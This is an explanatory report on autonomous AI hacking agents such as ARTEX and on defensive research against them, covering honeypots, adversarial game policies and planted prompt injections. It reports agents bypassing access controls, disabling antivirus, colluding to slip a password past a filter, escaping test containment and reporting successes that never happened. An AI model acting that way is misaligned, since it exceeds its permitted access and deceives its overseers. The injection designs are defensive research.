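# Studying hostile autonomous AI agents to find and use their weaknesses

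## What a hostile AI agent is and where it can fail

A hostile AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computers by itself, whether or not a person set that goal. It usually consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ordinary software that executes the model's commands and returns the results. Attackers have automated their work since the internet worms of the 1980s. Unlike a worm, which follows steps its author wrote down, an agent can work out how to break into a system that nobody described to it.

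Criminals and state-backed groups used such agents in real intrusions in the second half of 2026. The most visible example was ARTEX, a free program that a developer using the name Autumn-27 put on the code-sharing site GitHub that July. In response, security researchers run the agents in laboratories, set traps for them on the open internet and search servers that careless attackers leave exposed. They are looking for faults that defenders can use to mislead an agent or to detect, trace or stop its attack.

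### Who sets the goal

In the simplest case, a criminal or a government hacker sets the agent's goal. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose agents searched GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to prove their identity to each other, and then used them to act inside the organisations that had leaked them. How much the human does after setting the goal varies. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that a person steered the agents at key decision points in one large ARTEX campaign. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system, found by Google's analysts, that compared web applications before and after a security patch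 to work out the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it without a human operator.

Policy researchers call an agent at the far end of this scale a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. To keep running, it would also have to find computing power and money, coordinate its copies and evade shutdown. The agents of 2026 fall short of that, but Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

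Many attackers have taken over existing tools for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises an attack to find weaknesses, instead of building their own agents. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. A ready-made harness for attacks or authorised tests is called an agentic offensive framework, a term that Infosecurity Magazine takes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Examples include ARTEX, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CAIRN. The code is the same whether or not the system's owner has consented to its use. This helps researchers, who can install the attackers' tool and experiment on it. However, a security team that sees ARTEX at work on its network may not be able to tell from the traffic whether a colleague ordered a test.

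An agent can also attack without being asked to. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, researchers at the AI security company Irregular built a simulated corporate network for a fictional firm, MegaCorp, and gave agents running on standard commercial models three routine office jobs. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or hacking.

One job was to fetch a document from the company wiki. The lead agent delegated this to a subordinate, and when the server denied access, the lead agent would not accept that as a reason to fail. The subordinate then read the wiki's source code, found a secret key that a programmer had left there, forged an administrator's login and took the document. In the backup job, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When Windows Defender blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a script, used it to switch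 Defender off and finished the job. The remaining job was to write social-media posts from internal documents. A filter blocked a post that contained a password. One of the two agents persuaded the other to drop its objections by claiming that management had approved the post, and together they encoded the password in the text so that the filter missed it.

The social-media case is weaker evidence than the other two because a malicious user had asked the agents to include the password, and they chose only how to do it. Irregular also says only that such behaviour occurs in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which shows that it happens but gives little idea of how often. Still, the behaviour arose under ordinary conditions. The agents could run any command they liked, their instructions urged them to get past errors, and a model trained on a lot of security writing appears to respond to "access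 denied" by investigating as a security researcher would. The behaviour got worse when one agent in a pair kept rejecting the other's reports of failure. Irregular's researchers think other factors probably contribute too.

Something similar has happened outside simulations. An OpenAI model under test broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a researcher's ARTEX agent got out of its test environment and into a sales application at the software firm WorkOS. Both incidents were failures of containment, the technical limits that keep an attacking agent under test away from outside systems.

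### The loop and its parts

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, the harness sends it a message containing the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated message back to the model. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit on time or money.

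The agent's tools are mostly programs that human attackers already use, such as network scanners, a browser and a command line. The harness stores the agent's memory because the model retains nothing between messages. The agent also needs credentials, both the keys to the account that pays for the model and any passwords it steals.

Unlike a script, an agent reads the response to each action and adjusts. A script that meets an unexpected login page stops or carries on regardless. The defender controls the machine that sends the response, so on every turn of the loop the defender has a chance to write text that the model will read.

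ARTEX divides the loop among several agents. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* summarizes Microsoft's analysis of the program in detail. The operator defines the targets, and a "goals model" breaks the task into objectives that the program can check. A planner agent reads the stored record and issues short orders called intents. Worker agents carry out the intents with a command line and attack tools and add their findings to the record. Each new entry prompts the planner to choose again. Finally, a reporter agent writes up the steps and the proof.

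The record has two parts, both in an ordinary database. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, an asset graph maps what the target owns, such as domains, servers and services, while an exploration graph holds every goal, every step tried and every weakness found, with links to the assets concerned. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it calls an outside one over an API, which lets one program use another across a network. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the FBI found attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which showed no visible guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. If one key runs out of quota, ARTEX switches to another key or provider.

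Suppose an operator enters the address of a company's customer portal and asks for access to customer records. The goals model turns this request into a checkable goal, such as obtaining one record that only an employee could see. The asset graph is almost empty, so the planner's first intent is to map the portal. A worker passes the intent to the model, which replies with a scanning command. The harness runs the command, and the portal's responses come back as text: a login page, a password-reset form, and a forgotten backup file. The worker adds all three to the asset graph.

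The planner now assigns leads to workers. One worker tries the reset form, is blocked, and tries again from a different internet address, a behavior that SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* also describes. Another opens the backup file and finds a password. The password works, the exploration graph records a success, and the planner sends a worker to explore what is behind the login. If the backup file was bait, everything the agent does from then on is based on information the defender made up.

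### Weaknesses in the model

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In August 2026 an intruder tried to load false tool descriptions onto a decoy server that belonged to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), the descriptions would have instructed a visiting agent to send credentials to an outside server, though AWS saw no agent use them. In defensive prompt injection, a defender uses the same method to disrupt an attacking agent, for example by planting a file note with an instruction to stop.

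An attack agent's misplaced trust can be exploited without a planted instruction, because the agent has to open what it finds. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which the security firm NebuSec used this weakness to run its own code inside ARTEX. The traps that worked contained no prompt injection.

In some of those tests, agents also overcommitted to their goal. They noted that running code from an unknown source was dangerous, then ran it because they expected it to bring them closer to the goal, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. This is the recognition–action gap, an agent's tendency to act on something it has itself described as a probable trap. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at AWS, has seen a related pattern in agents that work for defenders. In Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní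 agenty*, he says that agents given an impossible task persist and begin to try absurd things, such as breaking out of their sandboxes.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* also notes that researchers at the security firm Check Point found ARTEX agents still fail and report successes that never happened. Better systems do this less often. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, an agent system named ARTEMIS searched a university network of about 8,000 machines and beat nine of ten human professionals. It found nine genuine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid.

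An attack can succeed even when the AI behind it gets a fact wrong. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes an intrusion in which the attacker's script pointed to a GitHub repository that did not exist. Investigators at Sysdig took this as a sign that a language model had written the script. The attacker had already gained full administrator rights in under ten minutes.

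### Weaknesses in the harness

The harness determines how much damage a mistake by the model can do, and the version of ARTEX that NebuSec tested did little to limit that damage. The main program, all the workers and every command the model wrote ran with the highest level of privilege inside one container, a walled-off software environment. The same container held the keys to the language model, the database password and the key that secures the operator's console, and nothing restricted its outgoing connections, so one bad file could expose the whole operation.

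The workers, three of which run in parallel by default, had the same privileges but did not pass warnings to each other. @IT reports cases in which one worker recorded that a file was dangerous and another loaded it anyway. Some agents later reported the break-in on their own machine as a flaw in the target.

Hostile agents are also limited by time and money. An agent that stops after a fixed period can use up that time on worthless leads. Providers of commercial models charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, so the operator pays for every page of rubbish the agent processes. Speed also makes an agent easier to detect. By default ARTEX does not conceal its activity, and its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages of an attack stand out in server logs, as Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) explains. The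 UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", and has warned that later ones may not make that trade.

### Weaknesses in the operator

The people who install these systems make old-fashioned mistakes. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines that exposed an ARTEX console to the public internet, along with 32 open directories on such machines. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* also reports that CrowdStrike traced an attack on South Korean banks partly through directories where the attackers had left their prompts, session histories and settings. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another server, found by Google's analysts, that exposed an agent's instruction files and memory folders.

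An agent that uses stolen keys also risks exposing its history. The model remembers nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the relevant history with each one, and whoever runs the model service can read it. In October and November 2026, ARTEX agents sent such requests to decoys that Amazon had disguised as popular model services. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the requests contained the agents' operating memory and showed a campaign that paid for its model with stolen keys and used the model to steal more keys. An owner who notices the theft can also cancel a key, although ARTEX's automatic switching limits the disruption.

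Some of these weaknesses will probably last longer than others. An operator can close an open directory in a minute, and a competent programmer could give each ARTEX worker its own disposable container. The model's exposure to hostile text is harder to remove, because the agent has to read what its target sends back to attack it.

### The defender's traps

Most ways of using these weaknesses involve bait. A honeypot is a system with no legitimate use, set up so that its operators can detect and study anyone who interacts with it. AWS runs a worldwide network of honeypots called MadPot. In one year, the fastest first visit to one of its sensors came 87 seconds after the sensor went live.

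A decoy is a fake file, service, page or account meant to attract an attacker. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys under the name "canaries", ran ARTEX 59 times in an AWS environment. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes.

A honeytoken is a fake credential or key whose use reveals an intruder of any kind. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid working decoy keys in 300 software packages on public registries. Half the cloud keys in the first batch were used within 51 seconds of publication, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). Automated scanners used the keys, and nothing in their behaviour required a language model.

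A tarpit is a decoy built to waste an attacker's time and money, such as a server that answers every request very slowly. Punto Informatico's *ARTEX è diventato il tool AI preferito dai cybercriminali* mentions a related trick that Microsoft advises, which is to plant false proof that the agent has reached its goal. This exploits agents' tendency to imagine that they have succeeded. More elaborate defences send a confirmed attacker to a shadow copy, an isolated duplicate of a real application. Researchers then have to distinguish the agent's successes against the copy from real compromise, meaning success against the genuine target.

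### What the defender can see

People who test their own agent can read every message to and from the model and can run the same task fifty times with one detail changed. A defender under attack sees only a single run, from the outside, as requests to a server or commands in a shell. The defender can't see the model, its instructions or what the operator is doing. Fingerprinting, the attempt to infer which model or harness is attacking, therefore has to rely on the traces the attack leaves on the target, and operators can change some of these at will.

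It can be hard to tell whether an attacker is an AI agent. On one AWS decoy server, a visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and correctly used tools it could not have seen before. AWS's analysts reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have mistyped something, while a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar tools. They still had only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent.

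It is just as hard to tell why an attack stopped. The trap may have worked, the budget may have run out, or the operator may have stopped for the night. Hacking back, which means accessing the attacker's machine or data in response to an attack, could answer such questions, but at considerable legal risk. Defenders can also learn about the attack from exposed servers and decoy model services without hacking back, but these provide only the agent's own account of its work. Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target named in the records it captured.

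## Theory and game experiments: why a capable agent can be exploited

A program can beat nearly everyone at a game and still lose to a weak opponent that has found a weakness it can exploit. Researchers call that opponent's strategy an adversarial policy, where a policy is the rule a player uses to choose its action in each situation. Between 2019 and 2024 they developed the idea on simulated robots and Go programs. Their results suggest that a hostile agent skilled at breaking into systems can still fall for traps, and that defenders can search for its weaknesses with systematic experiments.

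### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

Strong game programs usually learn by self-play, which means playing huge numbers of games against versions of themselves. The developer then stops the training and releases the program with its policy frozen. This gives an opponent an opening, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out formally. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the player's own action a and the opponent's action b:

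next state = T(s, a, b)

If the opponent's policy π never changes, b is only a random draw from π(s), so the player can treat it as part of the rules:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

The opponent is now part of the environment, so the learner faces a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) can work on. The learner only needs to play against the opponent many times, without seeing inside the opponent's network.

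A strategy learned against one opponent may be useless against anyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper will win more often than lose against someone who throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, but will lose every round to someone who always throws scissors.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on simulated humanoid robots that had already trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. A blocker trained for 20 million steps against the runner, which was no longer learning, won 86% of the time. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

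Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone didn't explain the adversary's wins. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, though it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw. A hostile agent can't protect itself by ignoring its target in the same way, because it has to read the target's responses.

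The method worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, an adversary that knelt in the middle of the ring made one victim fall in 88% of bouts. Against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did. Retraining the runner cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it.

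### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The robots played worse than people would, so greater skill might have removed the problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. Their adversary learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

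The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was leading on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the threat until one move before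 the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary still loses to human amateurs.

The adversary did poorly against programs it had never played, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People had much more success applying its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other players used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs. Defenders rarely know which model an attacker is using, so a trap tuned to one agent may fail. A weakness that a person can describe in general terms is more likely to be exploitable in other agents.

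### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new versions. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was a later KataGo with more than twice as much practice on ring positions. An adversary beat it in 91% of games with a new trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The second was a version put through nine rounds of attack and retraining. It learned to beat every adversary from those rounds except the last, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power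 as the defended program, beat it in 81% of games. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so the original network design was not the cause. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never have to learn about certain positions.

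The defences did make attacks harder. The 81% figure applies when the program searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, the same adversary won only 4% of games, but another still won 42% at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program from any single fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

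If the same pattern holds for hostile agents, attackers who expect traps will quickly learn to avoid familiar ones but keep falling for new ones. Defenders would then have to keep inventing traps, which could take more effort than learning to avoid them.

Newer studies have also found exploitable agents in other games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner faced policies produced by several training methods, including some that use a population of opponents. The policies trained with a population were generally harder to exploit, but the learner eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that later versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, were harder to exploit. Opponents trained to exploit an early version gained about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later versions gained about 0.25. These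 tests can reveal weaknesses but can't rule out others, since a better learner might have found more.

*GPT-Red* (2026) extends the method to language models by training one model to write prompt injections against others. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but worse at beating models they had not trained against. Training against many defenders pushed the attacker to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. A security team that tests its decoys against a single ARTEX setup should likewise expect them to work less well against other setups.

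### From games to hostile agents

In a network attack, the hostile agent is in KataGo's position, and the defender is the adversary looking for blind spots. The defender can practise on a copy of ARTEX, much as the Go researchers practised on KataGo.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, wrote down a model of the contest as the basis for Mantis, their system for planting instructions in an attacker's path. At step t, an agent A with the objective obj meets an environment in state env(t). It chooses an action, which produces the next state:

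A(obj, env(t), t) → action → env(t+1)

The environment includes the machine under attack, which belongs to the defender. The defender can therefore apply a change D before the agent sees the state:

A(obj, D(env(t)), t) → action chosen under the defender's influence → env(t+1)

If the backup file on the customer portal is bait, D is the addition of that file. Its effect can build up because the result of opening the file becomes part of the next state.

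In the model, the attacking agent wins if it reaches its objective within a set number of actions. The defender wins only if the agent fails and the defender also sabotages it in a chosen way, such as by trapping it in a loop. If the agent simply gives up, neither side wins.

Predicting that a trap will keep working requires assuming that the agent reads the response, cannot check it independently and does not adapt to the defence. Reading is hard to avoid, but a harness can discard part of a response before the language model sees it. An agent can sometimes check a claim using a source the defender does not control, for example by comparing a program with its published source code. If the agent adapts, its policy is no longer fixed, so the game no longer reduces to a one-player problem. In the experiments of Pasquini and colleagues, agents that entered an endless maze of fake folders never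 turned back. An attacker who expects such mazes could limit the agent's exploration, and the game model alone does not show how much of the defender's advantage would remain.

The comparison with Go also has practical limits. A Go program can play millions of games with a clear winner, while a realistic attack may take hours, cost money and end ambiguously. Pasquini and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the attacker's model nor its objective, which is more realistic than assuming the defender has a copy of the attacker, and the attacker's operator can also switch models overnight.

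### How soon an agent meets a decoy

A defender does not need to control every response, because one touched decoy may be enough to raise an alarm. Suppose 5% of the objects that would attract an agent, such as files, keys and login pages, are decoys. If the agent chooses at random and each choice is independent, it has a 95% chance of avoiding a decoy each time. The chance that it hits at least one in n probes is:

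1 − 0.95^n

If 5% of objects are decoys, an agent that probes at random has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one in 10 probes and about an 87% chance in 40. An agent that probes many objects will therefore probably set off an alarm even where decoys are rare. The chance is slightly higher if it never probes the same object twice. With 10 decoys among 200 objects, it hits at least one in 40 probes about 90% of the time.

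Real choices are rarely independent. If the same 200 objects are in 20 folders of ten, with all ten decoys in one folder, an agent that picks a folder at random and opens everything in it has only a 5% chance of meeting a decoy in its first 10 probes, and a 20% chance in its first 40. The average number of decoys touched is the same as with independent choices, but the agent now touches either all ten or none. Spreading the decoys across folders therefore makes an early alarm more likely.

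The chance of a hit also depends on how the agent chooses what to probe. If each decoy is twice as attractive as a real object, the chance of a hit within 10 probes rises from 40% to about 63%. If the agent recognises and skips four decoys in five but never skips a real object, the chance falls to about 10%, and even with 40 probes it is only about a third. Tracebit found that all 59 ARTEX runs touched a decoy. This could be because the agent probes widely, finds decoys especially attractive, or both, and the hit rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

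### Feedback the attacker cannot trust

An agent that skips suspicious objects will also skip some real ones. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) calculated the losses from this kind of caution in automated jailbreaking in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*. In a jailbreak, an attacker looks for a prompt that makes a language model produce forbidden content. The attacking program sends many prompts, and a second model, the judge, flags the replies that look like successes. The attacker has time to verify only a few of the flagged replies.

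The usual defence is to refuse, and a judge can easily recognise a refusal and move on. Let m be the chance that the defence misses a harmful reply, and r the chance that the judge recognises a genuine success. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would work if the defence did not catch the reply. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is then:

1 − (1 − m·r)^N

If m is 5% and r is 97%, 100 attempts succeed about 99% of the time. With enough attempts, success becomes almost certain.

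Now suppose the defence answers suspicious prompts with text that looks cooperative but is useless. Let f be the chance that the judge mistakes such a reply for a success. Genuine successes reach the attacker's shortlist at the rate m·r, and fakes reach it at the rate f·(1 − m). If the attacker can verify K candidates, the chance of finding a genuine one stays below a ceiling, however many prompts the program sends:

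1 − (1 + m·r / (f·(1 − m)))^(−K)

If f is 71%, about one in 15 shortlisted replies is genuine. An attacker who verifies one candidate has at most a 6.7% chance of success, and one who verifies five has at most 29%. These limits apply to one round of attempts, so an attacker who can check candidates in every round gets further chances.

Soosahabi and Namsani tested the idea with three attack programs and 50 forbidden requests. Between 6% and 20% of the attacks produced actually harmful content when the defense was refusal, compared with 0% to 2% when it was misdirection. With misdirection, one program, GPTFuzz, stopped after an average of six or seven attempts instead of more than 30, usually because its judge had accepted a fake.

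The calculations are less favourable to the defender when the attacker expects misdirection. Combining six judges under a strict rule cut f from 71% to 8% and r from 97% to 82%, so the attacker was much harder to fool but missed more genuine successes. The ceiling rose from 6.7% to 35% with one check, and from 29% to 88% with five, which leaves the defender with little protection.

The defender did better in the one experiment with a forewarned attacker. The researchers warned the judge in PAIR, an attack program, about misleading replies and made it confirm each apparent success. PAIR then had two genuine successes in 50, compared with none against misdirection without the warning and five against refusals. These numbers are small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

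The analysis does not cover attacks in which every result is easy to verify directly, and many network intrusions include steps whose results are easy to verify. An agent that finds a password can find out whether it works by trying it, although this raises the alarm if the password is a honeytoken. Misdirection is probably more useful when success is harder to verify, for example when an agent has to decide whether a stolen customer database is real. Agents also do not always check. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) told ARTEX to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but it still reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks.

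### When the attacker expects deception

Game theorists assume that the attacker knows the defender may be lying and responds as well as possible. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other reacts to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes security games in which the defender commits to a randomised plan, an approach that Los Angeles International Airport has used. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to honeypots. A defender with only a few honeypots should vary their positions at random, with probabilities chosen so that an attacker who has studied the pattern gains as little as possible. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a dynamic version of the game for attacks in several stages.

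Expecting honeypots does not necessarily make an attacker stay away. *Deception by Design* (2015) contains a simple game in which an attacker either attacks a system or withdraws. Breaking into a real system is worth v, any attack costs c, and hitting a honeypot costs an extra h. If p is the chance that the system is a honeypot, attacking pays as long as:

p < (v − c) / (v + h)

Suppose v is 10, c is 1 and h is 5. The attacker should attack unless the chance that the target is a honeypot exceeds 60%. If the attacker loses nothing by being caught (h = 0), the threshold rises to 90%. Decoys that make up 5% of a network will therefore not deter an operator who can easily start another agent, though they may still reveal the attack. The defender in this game can also disguise real systems as honeypots, which works only on attackers who expect traps.

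Disguises are rarely perfect, so *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) gives the attacker a detector that sometimes recognises a disguise and sometimes raises a false alarm. The paper proves that the game has no equilibrium in which the defender's signals fully reveal which systems are real, because the defender would always gain by changing them. The attacker has to combine the detector's warning with what it already knows about how common honeypots are.

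Suppose again that 5% of systems are honeypots, and that the detector flags 80% of them along with 10% of real systems. By Bayes' rule, a flagged system has only about a 30% chance of being a honeypot. With the costs above, the attacker should still attack it.

Better detectors can change the defender's behaviour too. In *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017), the risk of detection makes the defender mostly truthful under some conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that an attacker's ability to detect honeypots always helps the attacker and sometimes also helps the defender, which is possible because the game is not zero-sum. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) avoids some of the risk of detection by allowing the defender only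 "stealthy" deceptions.

All this depends on how closely a language-model agent resembles the calculating attacker assumed in the theory. Schroeder de Witt points out that classical security games assume perfect rationality, while real agents have to spend resources on computation. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models an attacker that favours better options but doesn't always choose the best one, and treats deception as a safeguard against a wrong guess about the attacker.

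The honeypot game also suggests a less obvious explanation for the recognition–action gap. Opening a suspected trap may be a reasonable bet if the possible reward is large and the operator would lose almost nothing by being discovered. That explanation is much weaker for the ARTEX agents that ran unknown code alongside their operator's keys.

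## Laboratory tests of instructions planted for the attacker's model

Defensive prompt injection plants instructions for the attacking model, whereas an ordinary decoy only misleads an attacker about what is real. Three groups published versions in October 2024, and the technique worked very well in laboratory tests. Models have since become much better at spotting planted instructions, so the early success rates are a poor guide to how well it works against the agents of late 2026. A newer variant, meant to make the model refuse to continue, did well in tests in July 2026, but it depends on safeguards that some attackers can remove.

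### How Mantis works

Mantis, the system built by Pasquini and colleagues, runs on the machine it protects, next to the real services. It doesn't require information about those services' weaknesses. It draws the agent to a decoy and sends back a hidden message once the agent breaks in.

The decoy is either a file server that lets anyone log in without a password or a web login page with a well-known flaw that lets visitors run database commands through the form. The page displays a database error that hints at the flaw. Both weaknesses are common in hacking contests, and models learn much of what they know about security from public material on those contests. The researchers therefore expected agents to find the decoys hard to resist. They compare the decoys to a supernormal stimulus, biologists' term for an exaggerated signal that an animal prefers to the real thing.

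Mantis can hide a hint that the decoy is vulnerable in the line the decoy uses to identify itself to visitors. It sends the planted instruction only after the agent exploits the decoy. Someone who breaks through a login page is very probably hostile, but logging in to an open file server is weaker evidence, since a curious but harmless visitor might do the same. Waiting also makes the instruction more effective, because the researchers found that agents were easier to steer just after they had made progress.

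The decoy puts the message in its next reply, using formatting that terminals and browsers do not display. A person looking at the screen does not see it, but the harness passes the raw text to the model. Messages that presented the defender's instruction as the next step of the attack worked better than blunt orders to ignore all earlier instructions.

In tarpit mode, Mantis uses the message to send the agent to a fake file server that supposedly contains what it needs. Whenever the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates new subfolders with names that suggest passwords or backups and repeats the message, so the tree has no end. The server accepts only a few simple commands, which makes it hard for the agent to find a shortcut. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once. A person would find the endless folders absurd, but the agents kept exploring them, which would have increased their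 operator's bill.

The cost depended on the harness. PentestGPTAuto, which includes its most recent results in each request, cost more to run in the tarpit than AutoPenAgent, which summarises them. HackingBuddyGPT cut off long text and cost very little. An operator can therefore limit the expense with ordinary memory management, even if the agent never detects the trap.

In counterattack mode, the message leads the agent to run a program on its own machine that gives the defender a command line there. The defender could then gather evidence or shut the attack down. Models often rejected an openly malicious command, so Mantis concealed what the program would do. The agent's operator can limit the damage by running it in a sealed environment. A defender who uses this mode outside a laboratory is hacking back, which carries legal risks.

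### What the Mantis tests measured

The first tests used PentestGPTAuto, an automated version of a penetration-testing assistant, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its targets were three very easy machines on HackTheBox, a training platform for hackers. The agent had up to 30 rounds to break in and retrieve a hidden file. With no defence in place, it succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts.

With Mantis running, the defender won only if it protected the file and got the agent either to open the connection or to stay in the tarpit until its rounds ran out. Pasquini and colleagues report success rates of about 95.5% for the defender and below 5% for the attacker. These figures match their own counts only if the weakest combination, in which the web page led to the tarpit, is left out. With it included, the defender won 224 of 240 runs, or 93%, and the agent got the file in 15. The counterattack worked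 in all 60 runs that used the file server as the decoy.

A November 2024 revision of the paper added tests with AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The defender's success rate was about 95.4% and the attacker's was below 3%, so the result did not depend on one harness or one company's models.

When Mantis failed, the agent had usually not received the message. It made a mistake while attacking the decoy login page, gave up after a few tries and moved on to the real service. A decoy that is slightly too hard to break into can therefore leave the real service exposed.

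The researchers chose easy machines so that they could attribute failed attacks to Mantis. On two harder machines, the agent failed all ten attempts without any defence. It still targeted the decoy every time Mantis was present, but these runs could not show whether Mantis stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The tests show that the agents followed the planted instructions, but not how much protection the decoys would have given by themselves, because no test used the same decoys without the messages.

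### Messages in a server's greeting

In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a 2024 Cambridge master's thesis supervised by Adrian Weller, Heckel delivered the message earlier in the attack. The honeypot was a remote-login server that let nobody in, and Heckel put the message in the greeting that such servers send to anyone who connects. A routine network scan records this greeting, so the agent reads it before attacking anything.

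This can stop an attack sooner than Mantis can, but harmless scanners receive the same text. The message may also never reach the model. As Heckel points out, an attacker can use ordinary scripts for the early stages or convert scan results into a fixed format before the model sees them.

The agent had a network scanner, a command line and the attack toolkit Metasploit, and ran on Llama-405B, Mistral-Large-2 or GPT-4o. Heckel tried each kind of message three times per model, then repeated the tests after warning the agent that scan results might contain a prompt injection. The table gives the number of runs in which the message worked, and the half point appears in Heckel's results.

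| Message | Agent not warned | Agent warned |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop the attack | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Pointer to a fake attack tool | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

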